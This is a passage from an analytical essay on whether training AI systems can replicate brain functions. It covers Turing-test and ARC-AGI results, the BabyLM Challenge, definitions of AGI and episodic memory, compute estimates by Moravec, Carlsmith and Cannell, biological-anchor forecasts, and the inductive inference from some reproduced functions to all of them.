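| ELIZA | 23% | No | No | No |

Someone who chose the standard after seeing these figures could report from one to four successes. Jones and Bergen had registered their hypotheses in advance and set 50 percent as the mark for being indistinguishable from a person. When they later repeated the test with 15-minute conversations, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time and LLaMa 56 percent.

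The models therefore passed, but it is less clear what the test measures. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. GPT-4o without the persona did no better than ELIZA, although it can answer far more questions, so the test seems a poor measure of intelligence. Jones and Bergen suggest that it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. This would also explain why interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person.

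Changing the conditions of a test may or may not change the result. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested a model in Finnish, where it was expected to do worse, and registered the prediction that judges would identify it more often than chance. Over 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed, contrary to the prediction. With so few games, though, the true share of correct verdicts among judges who reach one could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

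Speech made a much bigger difference. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best system human 38 percent of the time in English and 37 percent in Chinese, compared with 87 and 70 percent for real speakers. There is therefore good evidence that a suitably instructed model can pass for a stranger in a typed chat of up to 15 minutes. The evidence is much weaker for conversation in general, which also includes speaking aloud and talking to someone you have known for years.

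### Learning new rules

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to test how efficiently a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. Each of the three versions defines that ability differently.

A task in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same unstated rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The system being tested has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps this format but uses rules that are harder for machines, for instance because several rules interact or one depends on context. It also puts more weight on the cost of each answer.

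ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games that have no instructions. A player has to work out the goal by trying things and then reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so blindly trying everything leads to a low score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve all of these games.

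Language models on their own did very badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, and GPT-4o still scored only about 5 percent in 2024. Systems built specially for the benchmark did better, scoring about 20 percent in 2020 and over 50 percent in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 76 percent, or 88 percent with about 170 times as much compute. On ARC-AGI-2, the best systems scored in the single digits when it appeared, but less than a year later Google reported 77 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster, with the best score rising from about 0.5 percent at its release in March 2026 to 30 percent in July.

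Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got that July score and also got 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). A supporter and a sceptic could therefore have argued that summer about whether the model had replicated "learning new rules", each citing a correct score for it.

Naming the version of a benchmark may not be enough to determine a model's score. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported scores of both 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differed because of the harness, the software that shows the model the game, keeps track of what has happened and carries out the model's moves. The 62.7 percent score came from the foundation's standard harness, which treats models from every company alike. The harness behind the 99.9 percent score used OpenAI's own features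 for managing context, the information available to the model at each step. In a long game, a player who loses track of what an earlier move did may have to try it again, which uses up actions.

Both scores are correct, but they measure different systems. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The higher score measures what Astra can do in these games with OpenAI's software around it. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which is true only when that software is included. The foundation said it wasn't claiming Astra was a general intelligence. A definition that specified the software in advance would have prevented most of the confusion.

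### Learning language from a child's amount of input

A language model that writes good English after training on trillions of words has replicated the ability to write English, but not the ability to learn it from what a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests for the second ability. Entrants in its main track may train a model on at most 100 million words, roughly the most a child hears by early adolescence, and a smaller track allows 10 million.

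The BabyLM organisers have had to keep adding conditions. Some models in 2024 did better by going over the same text many times, so the 2025 rules limited models to about ten passes. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that dozens or hundreds of repetitions would be unrealistic for a child and would favour teams with more computers. The organisers also hid some of the tests until two weeks before the deadline so that entrants couldn't tailor their models to them.

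One of the main tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Guessing would score 50 percent. When the test's creators gave it to English speakers in 2020, individuals agreed with its answers about 89 percent of the time. The best English entry in the 2026 competition had scored 80.75 percent by early May, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The best Dutch and Chinese entries, trained on only 50 million words each, scored 81.7 and 78.6 percent on similar tests in those languages.

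Models trained on so little text do much worse on knowledge of the world than on grammar. In the 10-million-word track, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports that the organisers' standard model scored 65 percent on BLiMP but only 51 percent on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge on which guessing scores about 50. In the 100-million-word track, the best EWoK score was only 59.54 when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared. The claim that machines can learn "language" from a child's input is therefore fairly close to true if language means the grammatical choices BLiMP tests, but not if it includes knowing what the sentences are about.

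Since 2025, the competition has also tested whether models learn and process language as people do. One test compares the order in which a model learns words with the ages at which children learn them. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* found no reliable match for one of its models. It also found that the organisers' standard model tended to learn words later if children learn them early. Another test uses invented adjectives such as "cormasive" and checks whether a model prefers "cormasivity" or "cormasiveness" to the same degree as people. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the 2025 competition ranked entries separately for human-likeness and for performance on language tasks.

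Even with the word limit, the input differs from what a child hears. Of the 100 million words the organisers supplied in 2025, only 29 million were speech to children, while 41 million came from children's stories and a simplified Wikipedia. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) adds that with so little data, a model's inductive bias largely determines what it learns, so its resemblance to people means little unless there are independent reasons to think people share that bias. The paper also objects to judging models trained on children's input by how adults process language.

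These objections matter to a scientist who wants a model of a child, but less to an engineer who wants to train models on less text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) says that the competition has both aims. Charpentier and colleagues found that performance did not correlate completely with the compute used in training. The most effective entries changed the architecture or how the model was trained, so for the engineer, compute alone doesn't seem to be enough when the definition limits the data.

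### Lists of every ability

A full test of the argument from scale would need a list of functions, and some researchers have tried to write one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

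The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The list therefore has a basis independent of any AI system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this as a strength, because nobody can quietly drop an ability from the list after seeing that a system lacks it. The same paper criticizes the definition for leaving unclear whether performance with special prompting is enough. In the Turing test, such prompting raised the result from 36 to 73 percent.

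The method also limits what the list can contain. It finds abilities in which people differ, on tests psychologists have thought to give, and wasn't designed to find functions like sleep or the control of body temperature. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out movement and touch. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they dropped six physical or sensory abilities from a published list of 16. This is reasonable for a definition of general intelligence, but a system that scored 100 percent would not have replicated everything a brain does.

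A system's score depends on how the abilities are weighted as well as which ones are listed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a rival measure in which perceiving and moving count for half the total. A system that was perfect at every intellectual ability but couldn't move or touch anything would score 50 percent on that measure and could score 100 percent on the other.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because a strength in one area can then hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions could be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90 percent overall and zero for storing memories would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. The total is irrelevant to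 a claim about *all* functions, because a single zero refutes that claim.

### A definition of episodic memory

The zero for storing memories needs examining because many current AI products seem to remember their users. That ability includes episodic memory, the memory of particular events, such as what you had for lunch on Tuesday and where. The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the term in 1972, and later argued that it involves mentally reliving the event. Nobody can check whether an animal relives an event, so in 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested only whether scrub jays could remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. The jays preferred worms to peanuts, but some had learned that worms rot. These birds looked for the worms four hours after hiding both foods, but went to the peanuts after five days.

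A definition for machines can also leave out the reliving. The table gives one possible definition and shows how well it is met by a current language model connected to software that saves notes about its conversations and later adds the relevant ones to its input.

| Part of the definition | Requirement | Language model with stored notes |
|---|---|---|
| Range of inputs | Four weeks of a volunteer's ordinary life, from a camera and microphone the volunteer wears, then questions about single events | Falls short: such notes mostly cover typed conversations |
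| Outputs | What happened, where and when, or "I don't know" | Can produce them |
| Standard of success | Over fifty volunteers, as many right answers as they give about their own weeks, and no more invented events | Untested: it can't recover a detail that no note contains, but people forget most details too |
| Limits on time, energy and data | Ten seconds per answer; own notes allowed, but not the recordings; no limit on energy | Probably meets them |
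| Learning | Included: each event happens once, and nobody knows the questions in advance | Partly: it can save a note after one event, but its parameters stay the same |

Nobody seems to have run this test, but a system whose notes cover only typed chats would fail it. If the definition covered only four weeks of typed conversations, the same system might well beat people, who rarely remember the wording of a message for that long. If the definition banned notes, the system would fail at once, because conversations don't change its parameters.

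In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that looking up facts in a database can't replace a memory that builds up with experience. They call such workarounds with stored text "capability contortions" because they hide a weakness behind a strength. Reynolds similarly says current models use retrieval to "fake persistence". Yet a single saved sentence could answer one of the sample questions in *A Definition of AGI*: "What topic did we discuss yesterday with her?"

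Whether notes should count depends on what someone wants to know. A neurologist who tests a man for amnesia makes him put his diary away, because the test is meant to show what his brain can do. His employer may not care whether he uses a diary, as long as he turns up to meetings. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if he always carries it and trusts what is written in it. Notes clearly don't count towards the claim that a machine stores events as the brain does. But banning them seems arbitrary if the claim is that a machine can do the job of episodic memory. A better test of that claim would be to ask about details that nobody would think to write down, and see whether the machine does worse than people.

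### Whether the definition has to come first

One objection is that sciences often measure first and define later. People built thermometers in the seventeenth century, long before physicists could say what temperature was. If scientists had waited for a definition before measuring temperature, they might never have found one. On this view, researchers should build systems, compare them with brains and develop definitions from the results.

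Thermometer makers did have a provisional definition, however. They marked the levels that the liquid reached in melting ice and boiling water, and divided the space between them into equal steps. People needed these agreed marks to compare alcohol thermometers with mercury ones. The two kinds agreed at both marks but differed by several degrees in between, which showed that the definition was incomplete.

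A provisional definition is also enough for a first test of whether a network replicates a brain function that researchers don't understand. In 1924, John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach found that two students remembered more nonsense syllables after some hours of sleep than after the same number of hours awake. Researchers could define one function of sleep as producing this advantage, though the definition might turn out to be wrong about what sleep is for. A network would fail the test if it learned a list, went offline for eight hours and then reproduced no more of the list than a network that had kept working.

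Another objection, that engineers need only usefulness, is true but doesn't settle whether a system replicates a function of the brain. A company that sells a translation app doesn't have to define language, because its customers will soon tell it whether the app works. But usefulness doesn't imply replication, or the reverse. A diary is very useful to a man with amnesia, though nobody thinks it replicates his lost memory. A machine that reproduced human memory faithfully, including the forgetting, might be no use to him.

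Usefulness is also testable, for example by counting how many customers keep paying, but the result doesn't show which functions a system has replicated. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. That definition is precise enough to test, but they point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

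## From some reproduced functions to all of them

Suppose engineers define nine functions of the brain, train a network for each, and all nine networks pass their tests. Someone who concludes that training can replicate the brain's remaining functions too is reasoning roughly like this:

1. Training has produced systems that replicate some functions of the brain.
2. The brain's other functions resemble these in whatever way made training work.
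3. So training can produce systems that replicate the others, given enough compute.

The inference from some reproduced functions to all of them is inductive, so its conclusion could be false even if the evidence for it is good. The evidence is weaker if the remaining functions are unlike those already reproduced. Similarly, a hotel cleaner's key that has opened nine bedrooms will probably open a tenth, but she has little reason to expect it to open the manager's safe.

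The best-known attempts to show that the brain's other functions are similar enough to those already reproduced rely on comparing amounts of computation. If the brain's abilities differ mainly in how much computation they take, matching a few of them shows roughly how much the rest will require.

### Moravec's calculation from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began with a piece of neural tissue whose job he thought robots could already do. As Moravec explained in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), each of the million fibres in the optic nerve signals differences in brightness over space or time in one patch of the image. He treated these signals as detections of edges and motion, repeated about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina would take

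100 × 10^6 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would be this powerful in the 2020s.

This was a fairly good forecast of hardware. By 2020, a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10^14 operations per second. Moravec had become more cautious by 2009, when he thought closing the gap would take another 20 to 30 years, apparently because computers were no longer getting cheaper as quickly (Grace 2015). An earlier forecast of this kind did much worse. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), in 1970 the statistician I. J. Good used an estimate of the brain's size and the trend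 towards smaller components to predict that an intelligent machine would arrive in 1993, give or take ten years.

Fast hardware is useless without programs, but Moravec expected them to follow because AI had tended to improve as fast as researchers' computers did. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Robin Hanson asked whether this meant one could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec maintained that, under the circumstances, "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". He also thought the founders of AI had made a giant mistake by trying to copy only conscious reasoning, since most human intelligence is unconscious and needs far more computation.

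Moravec found some support in chess. Computers matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov, when their specialised processing power was about a thirtieth of what Moravec had calculated for a human brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so the result seemed to fit. But nobody had measured how much of his brain Kasparov used, so a three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible if computers had won with that much power.

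The calculation also depends on what the retina does and on how one scales up from it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) gives examples of retinal work that Moravec left out. When a regular series of flashes stops, for instance, the retina signals that the next flash is missing. Networks trained to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain need far more computation than Moravec allowed. Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second to cover all million fibres of the optic nerve, though he suspects that smaller networks could be enough. The table gives the whole-brain estimates he gets by scaling up both figures in different ways.

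| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | Whole brain, from Moravec's estimate | Whole brain, from networks that predict spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 times | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 times | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 times | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 times | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |

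The highest result is 100 million times the lowest. Moravec preferred to scale by mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg preferred to scale by number of neurons because the tissues are built differently. Choosing between them requires knowing how much computing the rest of the brain does per gram or per neuron, which nobody knows.

### Carlsmith's functional method

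Carlsmith gives the name "functional method" to any estimate that starts with a part of the brain whose function artificial systems can already approximate, and scales up from there. He also tried it on the visual cortex. A network called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10^9 operations to classify a photograph, and people can recognise about ten images a second, which makes 10^10 operations per second. In his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumed that fully human performance would take 100 times as much. He also assumed that classifying images uses 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity, which is between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain's. If it is 0.1 percent, the whole brain needs

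10^10 × 100 / 0.001 = 10^15 operations per second,

and if it is 0.01 percent, the brain needs 10^16. Carlsmith calls these assumptions "very made-up". His more extreme ones give results from about 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

He gives three reasons for trusting the functional method less than estimates that start from neurons and synapses:

- **Nobody knows how much computation it would take to replicate the function fully.** EfficientNet-B2 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. People know about 5,000 faces on average, according to one study, and can also recognise "that one mug" or "the chair from the living room".
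- **Nobody knows everything the visual cortex does.** In mice, the animal's own movements affect activity in the primary visual cortex, and so does its estimate of where it is in a maze. In a study of 307 neurons from the same region in monkeys, the picture on the screen explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing for only about half of them.
- **The retina differs from the rest of the brain.** It probably changes less with experience, it is highly specialised, and it has fewer connections that loop back. Moravec replied that evolution has perfected the retina, so it may do more computing for its size than average tissue.

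The differences between the retina and other tissue affect the inference as well as the estimates. If the retina is unusual, reproducing its functions is weak evidence that the same can be done for the rest of the brain.

Carlsmith's functional-method estimates only have to be large enough for *some* system to perform the brain's tasks. He doesn't use the method to argue that anyone will replicate the whole brain. An appendix covers limits on how people might build or train such a system, but his estimates don't have to satisfy them. Training a system can take far more computation than running it. He cites one image classifier that needs about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. He also warns that creating the right software could be "extremely (even prohibitively) difficult", even with computers fast enough to run it.

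### Cannell's comparison of brains and training runs

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, made a bolder argument in 2022 by comparing the computation that goes into learning. He proposed that the capability of a good learning system is roughly proportional to

P = C × T

where C is the number of operations in each step and T is the number of steps in its training. For a brain, he multiplied the number of synapses by 100 operations per second and by the number of seconds the animal takes to grow up. A honey bee has about 10^9 synapses and matures in about 10^6 seconds, so its brain gets 10^9 × 100 × 10^6 = 10^17 operations of training. The table gives some of his other figures.

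| System | Operations in training |
|---|---|
| Honey bee's brain | 10^17 |
| CLIP, a vision model from OpenAI | 10^21 |
| Owl monkey's visual cortex | 10^21 |
| Cat's brain | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven's brain | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, a model that plays the game Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3, a language model | 3 × 10^23 |
| The parts of the human brain that handle language | 10^24 |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 |

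In the table, CLIP and the monkey's visual cortex both took about 10^21 operations, and Cannell ranks CLIP's vision somewhere between a monkey's and a person's. GPT-3 took about a third as many operations as the language areas of a human brain, and had mastered grammar and much of the meaning of language. If compute explains both matches, enough of it might also reproduce the brain's other functions.

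The match for language depends heavily on which rate is used for synapses. They can operate about 100 times a second, but Cannell puts their average rate at about once a second. He uses the higher rate because present-day networks also do calculations for inactive connections. At the average rate, a human brain would perform only about 2 × 10^23 operations by the age of 30. GPT-3 would then have had more training than a whole human brain, yet it clearly couldn't do everything a person can.

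Other comparisons fit only loosely. Cannell suspects that most people would rank DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games, near a honey bee or a lizard, but by his own figures the bee's brain had 25 times as much training and the lizard's 2,500 times as much. The long-finned pilot whale may have more synapses than a person. To explain why whales have no technology, Cannell points out that they mature faster, live in the open ocean where there is less to learn, and have few chances to use tools. These explanations are sensible, but two of them are unrelated to the amount of compute.

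Cannell includes a system with far more compute than a brain and no intelligence. Between 2018 and 2022, people used the equivalent of 5 × 10^28 operations to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which is 5,000 times his figure for a human brain, and the machines learned nothing. This is consistent with his rule, which covers only flexible and efficient learning systems, but he accepts that someone has to find such a system first. He doesn't expect engineers to match human intelligence just by enlarging or combining existing models, and he says that new algorithms may be necessary. He thinks more hardware will lead to the right ones, because ideas are easy to come up with but testing them takes a lot of compute.

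### Whether the brain is uniform

Cannell expects the pattern to continue mainly because the human brain seems to be an ordinary primate brain made larger. Neuroscientists have found little evidence of any major new component in it. The neocortex, cerebellum, thalamus and basal ganglia have similar functions in other mammals. After our ancestors separated from other apes, evolution also had too little time to produce a new design, though enough to change the brain's size and lengthen childhood. Language then let people learn from each other's experience to an extent no other animal can.

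This is a good argument against the idea that a special human organ of intelligence will stop AI, but a much weaker reason to think that all the brain's functions are alike. A person's neocortex may be very similar to a monkey's but nothing like that person's own hypothalamus. Mammals also share the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes expects to find evolved instincts with no simple description.

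There is better evidence that the neocortex itself is fairly uniform. In experiments on newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. As the animals grew up, that tissue developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do. In 2000, his group reported that ferrets could see with the rewired tissue, although less sharply than normal. So the same tissue can learn to process sound or sight, depending on its input. If engineers find a learning method that works as well as the neocortex's, its success with vision should be good evidence that it would work for hearing, and perhaps for planning, but poor evidence that it would work for hunger or sleep.

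### Functions that researchers chose

The second premise is doubtful because the replicated functions aren't a random sample. Researchers favoured functions with plenty of data and a clear way to score performance. Training needs both, and many of the other functions lack them; there is no large set of labelled examples of good moods, for instance.

The same bias affects lists of results. Cannell says he chose his systems semi-randomly, by their impact and before calculating anything. That is a useful precaution, but he chose only from successful networks and brains. His table therefore couldn't include a large training run that taught a network nothing useful, which would be evidence against his rule. Companies also have little reason to announce such failures.

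A supporter can reply that sceptics chose many of the functions before machines reproduced them. A function that an opponent names beforehand is much better evidence than one that a supporter picks after succeeding. People once thought that planning several moves ahead made human intelligence special, and then the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. In 2010, recognising patterns seemed to be the hard part, but in 2012 a convolutional network became much better than earlier programs at recognising objects in photographs. The same thing happened with Go, and then with language.

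This reply is right about chess and language. But sceptics tended to name impressive intellectual abilities with clear standards of success, because those make good challenges. Hardly anyone said that computers would never regulate a body's temperature or need sleep. Cannell acknowledges that AI lags in controlling robots. He blames the lack of affordable bodies and the limited power and memory of chips small enough to fit inside them. That may be true, but one could explain away almost any failure similarly.

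### The chance of all the rest

A simple calculation shows how much harder it is to support a claim about all functions than a claim about the next one. Suppose that training has succeeded with nine functions out of nine, and that before seeing any results we considered every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Mathematicians call this a uniform prior. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century that after n successes in n attempts, the chance of success on the next attempt is

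(n + 1) / (n + 2).

For nine successes, this is 10/11, or about 91 percent. The chance that the next m attempts *all* succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

The probability that the next twenty functions will all be reproduced is 10/30, or one in three. For the next hundred, it is 10/110, or one in eleven. So someone could reasonably think that each new function is very likely to be reproduced, but that the whole set probably won't be.

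These figures assume that the nine functions are a fair sample, which they aren't. At the opposite extreme, suppose that results for functions with good data and a clear score are no evidence about functions without them. We would then have to treat the second group as if we had seen no attempts. The chance of reproducing any one of those functions would be 1/2, and the chance of reproducing all of the next twenty would be 1/21, or about 5 percent. The true chances are probably somewhere in between, since a better training method can help with both groups.

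Unreported failures make a large difference. If researchers had also tried and failed to replicate three other functions, the chance of replicating the next one would fall from 91 to 71 percent, and the chance of replicating all of the next twenty would fall from 33 percent to less than 2 percent. A failure today may become a success with more compute or a better method, as happened with Go. That is a reason to expect a higher success rate in future, but today's failures still belong in the count.

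The answer also depends on how we count functions. Recognising faces, animals and furniture could count as three successes or as one. If we count the nine successes as three, the chance of reproducing the next function is 4/5 and the chance of reproducing all of the next twenty is 1/6. The evidence is the same under either count, and there is no agreed list of brain functions to settle which count is right.

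Finally, a uniform prior gives almost no weight to the possibility that training works for *every* function. Suppose we give a 20 percent chance to the hypothesis that all the functions share something that makes them learnable, and spread the other 80 percent evenly over every success rate as before. Nine successes are certain if the hypothesis is true and have a 1/10 chance otherwise. Seeing them raises the probability of the hypothesis from 20 to about 71 percent, and the chance that the next twenty all succeed rises to about 81 percent. So a good reason to believe in a shared mechanism can matter much more than a few extra successes.

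### "Enough compute" and one system for everything

The phrase "enough compute" can make the conclusion impossible to test. If a network fails to replicate a function after 10^25 training operations, a supporter can say that it needed 10^27, and if that fails too, 10^30. A testable version has to set a limit, for example by predicting that a network trained with at most 10^27 operations will pass a specific test by 2030.

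Cannell's rule is better than this because it includes numbers. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, ten times his figure for a human brain. Systems released that year outperformed people on many tests, but GPT-5 still scored zero for storing long-term memories in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues. This suggests that matching a brain's compute doesn't automatically reproduce all of its functions. It doesn't refute Cannell, because he never claimed that a run of this size would be enough by itself, and he forecast human-level AI for 2026 to 2032.

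Cannell's forecast for ravens shows why a compute figure isn't enough without a definition of raven-level capability. He predicted AI "roughly as intelligent/capable as Ravens" between 2016 and 2024. One candidate is VPT, which learned from 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos and was then trained with rewards. It can craft diamond tools in the game, and Cannell placed it between a cat and a raven. A critic rated it well below a cat, arguing that it might just have memorised the strategies people use most often. Cannell replied that no cat could learn to craft diamond tools, even with its brain wired into the game.

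Both of them may be right, since a raven can't play Minecraft and VPT can't find food in a forest. By 2024, language models could write essays about ravens, but no robot could live like one. Nobody can say whether the forecast came true without a definition of a raven-level robot. For example, it could be defined as a robot that can hide twenty pieces of food in an unfamiliar wood and find fifteen of them the next day, without letting another animal see where they are.

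Even if researchers trained a separate network for each brain function, they might not be able to combine them into one system. When an ordinary network learns a new task, it may lose its ability to do an earlier one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The brain's functions also affect one another. For example, hunger makes people notice the smell of food, and poor sleep makes their memory worse. Separate networks for smell, hunger, sleep and memory would leave out these effects unless researchers defined them as functions too.

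### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

The most detailed attempt to put a limit on "enough compute" is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It estimated how much compute it would take to train AI that transforms the world, using several biological quantities as "anchors", including the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and the amount that evolution used. Cotra then forecast when that much compute would become affordable. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

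The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that forecasts based on biology are a trick that never works. A brain and an AI may use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses barely helps to predict how much the other needs. Similarly, people in 1950 could have known that a brain runs on about 20 watts and that computers already used thousands of times as much, but this wouldn't have helped anyone predict when computers would understand speech. Yudkowsky also expected some new approach to make the calculations irrelevant. Even so, he expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did.

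If Yudkowsky is right, his argument also undermines the comparisons by Moravec and Cannell. A network might need about as much compute as the visual cortex only by coincidence, and then the match wouldn't help predict how much compute it would take to reproduce another function.

One reply is that the anchors don't have to give the right date to be useful. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* defends Cotra's method as the best available estimate, and a companion article argues that the method is about "bounding, not pinpointing". On this view, if even a wasteful approach would work with a certain amount of compute, AI should arrive by the time that amount is available, or sooner if someone finds a better approach. But this works only if the wasteful approach would eventually succeed. Adding compute to an old chess program makes it play better chess, and no amount would make it recognise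 a face. The inference is supposed to show that existing methods would succeed at functions nobody has yet replicated, so it can't assume that they would.

Another reply is that researchers have kept finding better algorithms at a fairly steady rate, so forecasters can include new ideas in the trend. The record since 2020 gives this some support. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander says that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected has happened, and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends. The closest thing to an exception came around 2024, when companies began letting models do much more computation before answering. Alexander doesn't think this change was big enough to count, though someone who defines "paradigm shift" differently might disagree.

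Alexander also explains why Cotra's dates now look too late. She and a later forecaster expected effective training compute, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Over five years, that is a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. With the new figures, the later forecaster's model predicts AGI in about 2030.

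The largest error was in how fast algorithms improve. Cotra relied mainly on a study of ImageNet, which found that the compute needed to match one 2012 network halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers would find it harder to improve something they couldn't measure directly. Later research showed that algorithms can improve ten times as fast on hard problems as on easy ones, where people have already made the obvious improvements. The most influential forecast of its kind therefore underestimated progress, partly because Cotra generalised from one well-measured visual task to everything else. An unrepresentative sample can make progress look too slow as well as too fast.

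Forecasters who share Yudkowsky's doubts can make forecasts without comparing networks to brains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one such method, from the research group Epoch AI, which sets an upper limit on the compute needed for transformative AI by extrapolating how networks improve as they grow. But the method needs a score that improves smoothly with compute, such as how well language models predict text. Mood and sleep have no such score, so the method can't be extended to them yet.

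### What would strengthen the inference

The most useful change would be to choose the functions before anyone knows the results. Researchers could ask neuroscientists and psychologists to list a few hundred functions, including ones that no company wants, and draw twenty at random. They would then publish an exact definition of each function, a limit on training compute and a deadline. The BabyLM Challenge already limits the number of training words and hides some of its tests, but its organisers chose language because it interested them.

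Twenty successes out of twenty functions drawn at random from the experts' list would be much stronger evidence than nine hand-picked successes. With a uniform prior, the probability of success would then be 21/22 for the next function drawn from the list and 21/41, or just over half, for all of another twenty. Even this evidence wouldn't cover functions that the experts forgot to list or left out because they couldn't define them.

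Researchers would also need to publish their failures, including how much compute each attempt used. Suppose a network predicts a person's mood with 60 percent accuracy after 10^22 operations of training, 70 percent after 10^23 and 78 percent after 10^24. That would support the claim that it needs more compute. If accuracy stays at 60 percent as compute increases, as it might if the data leave out the person's hormone levels, supporters of that claim should look for better data or a different method before asking for more compute.

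A shared mechanism would help most, because it would explain why the successes should continue. The cleaner can be confident about a door she has never tried if a locksmith tells her that all the hotel's locks belong to one master system. For the brain, we would need evidence that one learning rule accounts for many functions, and an artificial version that learns those functions from similar data. The ferret experiments provide some initial evidence for the neocortex. Researchers could look for the rule's limits by checking which functions an animal has without learning them. A newborn mouse already breathes, sucks and sleeps, so success with a learning rule for the neocortex would give little reason to expect that those functions could be replicated too.
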